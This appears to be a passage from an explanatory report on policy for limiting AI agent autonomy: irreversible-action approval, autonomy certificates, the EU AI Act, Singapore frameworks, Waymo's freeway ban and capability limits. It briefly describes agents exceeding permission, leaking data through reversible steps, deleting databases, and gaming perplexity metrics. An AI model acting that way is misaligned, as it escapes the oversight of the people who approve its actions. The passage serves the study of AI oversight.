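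A narrower law that required approval only for irreversible actions would keep much of that value. Only 0.8% of the API tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask for approval about eight times, and a person can read eight requests properly. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied also cared whether they could undo an action and whether it matched what they had asked for.

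The 0.8% is based on Claude's judgment of single actions, but reversible actions can add up to permanent harm. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder, then make the folder public. Someone could delete the copy or make the folder private again, but neither would undo the leak once a stranger had downloaded the list. A law would also have to stop companies from mislabelling actions as reversible to avoid asking for approval. Both problems are easier to deal with than a thousand approval prompts a day.

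### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other agents could read the certificate before deciding whether to work with the agent.

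The assisted evaluation wouldn't be enough to support such a certificate, because it finds the least help an agent needs, whereas the certificate guarantees a minimum amount of human involvement. An agent certified for approval might be able to work alone, so the tester would have to try to make it act without permission, for instance by leaving a request unanswered or telling it that the user had already agreed.

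Certificates would also expire quickly, because a new tool or environment would require a renewal and AI companies replace their models every few months. If users can turn on automatic approval, the certificate would have to cover that setting or forbid it. Feng and colleagues also recognise that adjacent levels may differ little in risk. An agent that can earn money illegally once its user clicks "approve" is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

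Companies can use levels internally without waiting for an outside body. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates agents on 12 kinds of risk and adds Feng's user roles. Any agent whose user is only an observer goes into the highest tier, however low its other scores, and that tier calls for controls such as third-party validation. This rule prevents a low average score from hiding a serious risk, but it would put an agent that sorts holiday photos overnight in the same tier as one that trades shares.

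### Laws and agreements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on it too much), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must match the risk, the setting and the system's level of autonomy. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

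These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For systems built into regulated products such as machinery, Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the date as 2 August 2028.

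The Act also sorts systems by use rather than autonomy. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a manager makes every decision, while an agent that repairs a shop's checkout without supervision probably isn't. Sorting by use makes sense if the main concern is harm to people's rights, but it leaves much of the most autonomous software outside Article 14.

Singapore's government published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks companies to limit an agent's autonomy and access before deploying it, and to choose checkpoints that require a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a separate document by researchers, says developers should relax approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Whether Claude Code's new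 default meets that standard depends on what counts as proof of reliability. Anthropic tested the check extensively before switching it on for everyone, but it designed most of the tests and judged the results itself.

Regulators have more power over systems that need a permit to operate, such as driverless cars, than over office agents, for which no comparable permit exists. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. The ban limited only where the cars could be autonomous, and they kept running without drivers on city streets. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers,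 but that record comes from other roads, so the ban was reasonable.

International limits are much less advanced. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, but the decision doesn't restrict any weapon for now. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

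### Limiting capability instead

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Companies would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, and the limits would move as safeguards improved.

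A limit on capability would apply to a model once, before deployment, whereas a limit on autonomy has to work in every deployment, even when users change the settings. A capability limit would also address a danger that approval rules miss, which is that people may be unable to judge what they are approving. For example, if a finance minister has to approve every plan from a superhuman AI adviser but can't judge the plans, keeping the adviser's capabilities at a level humans can understand would help her more than requiring another approval.

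Capability is hard to measure well enough to limit. OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results and could make them much better at long tasks while their perplexity stayed within the limit. Kaplan isn't a neutral critic, since Anthropic would have to obey such a limit too, but anyone proposing perplexity as the measure would need to answer his objection.

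Even a perfect measure of an agent's ability would not capture some risks, because an agent much less capable than a human can still delete a database if someone gives it the password and stops watching.
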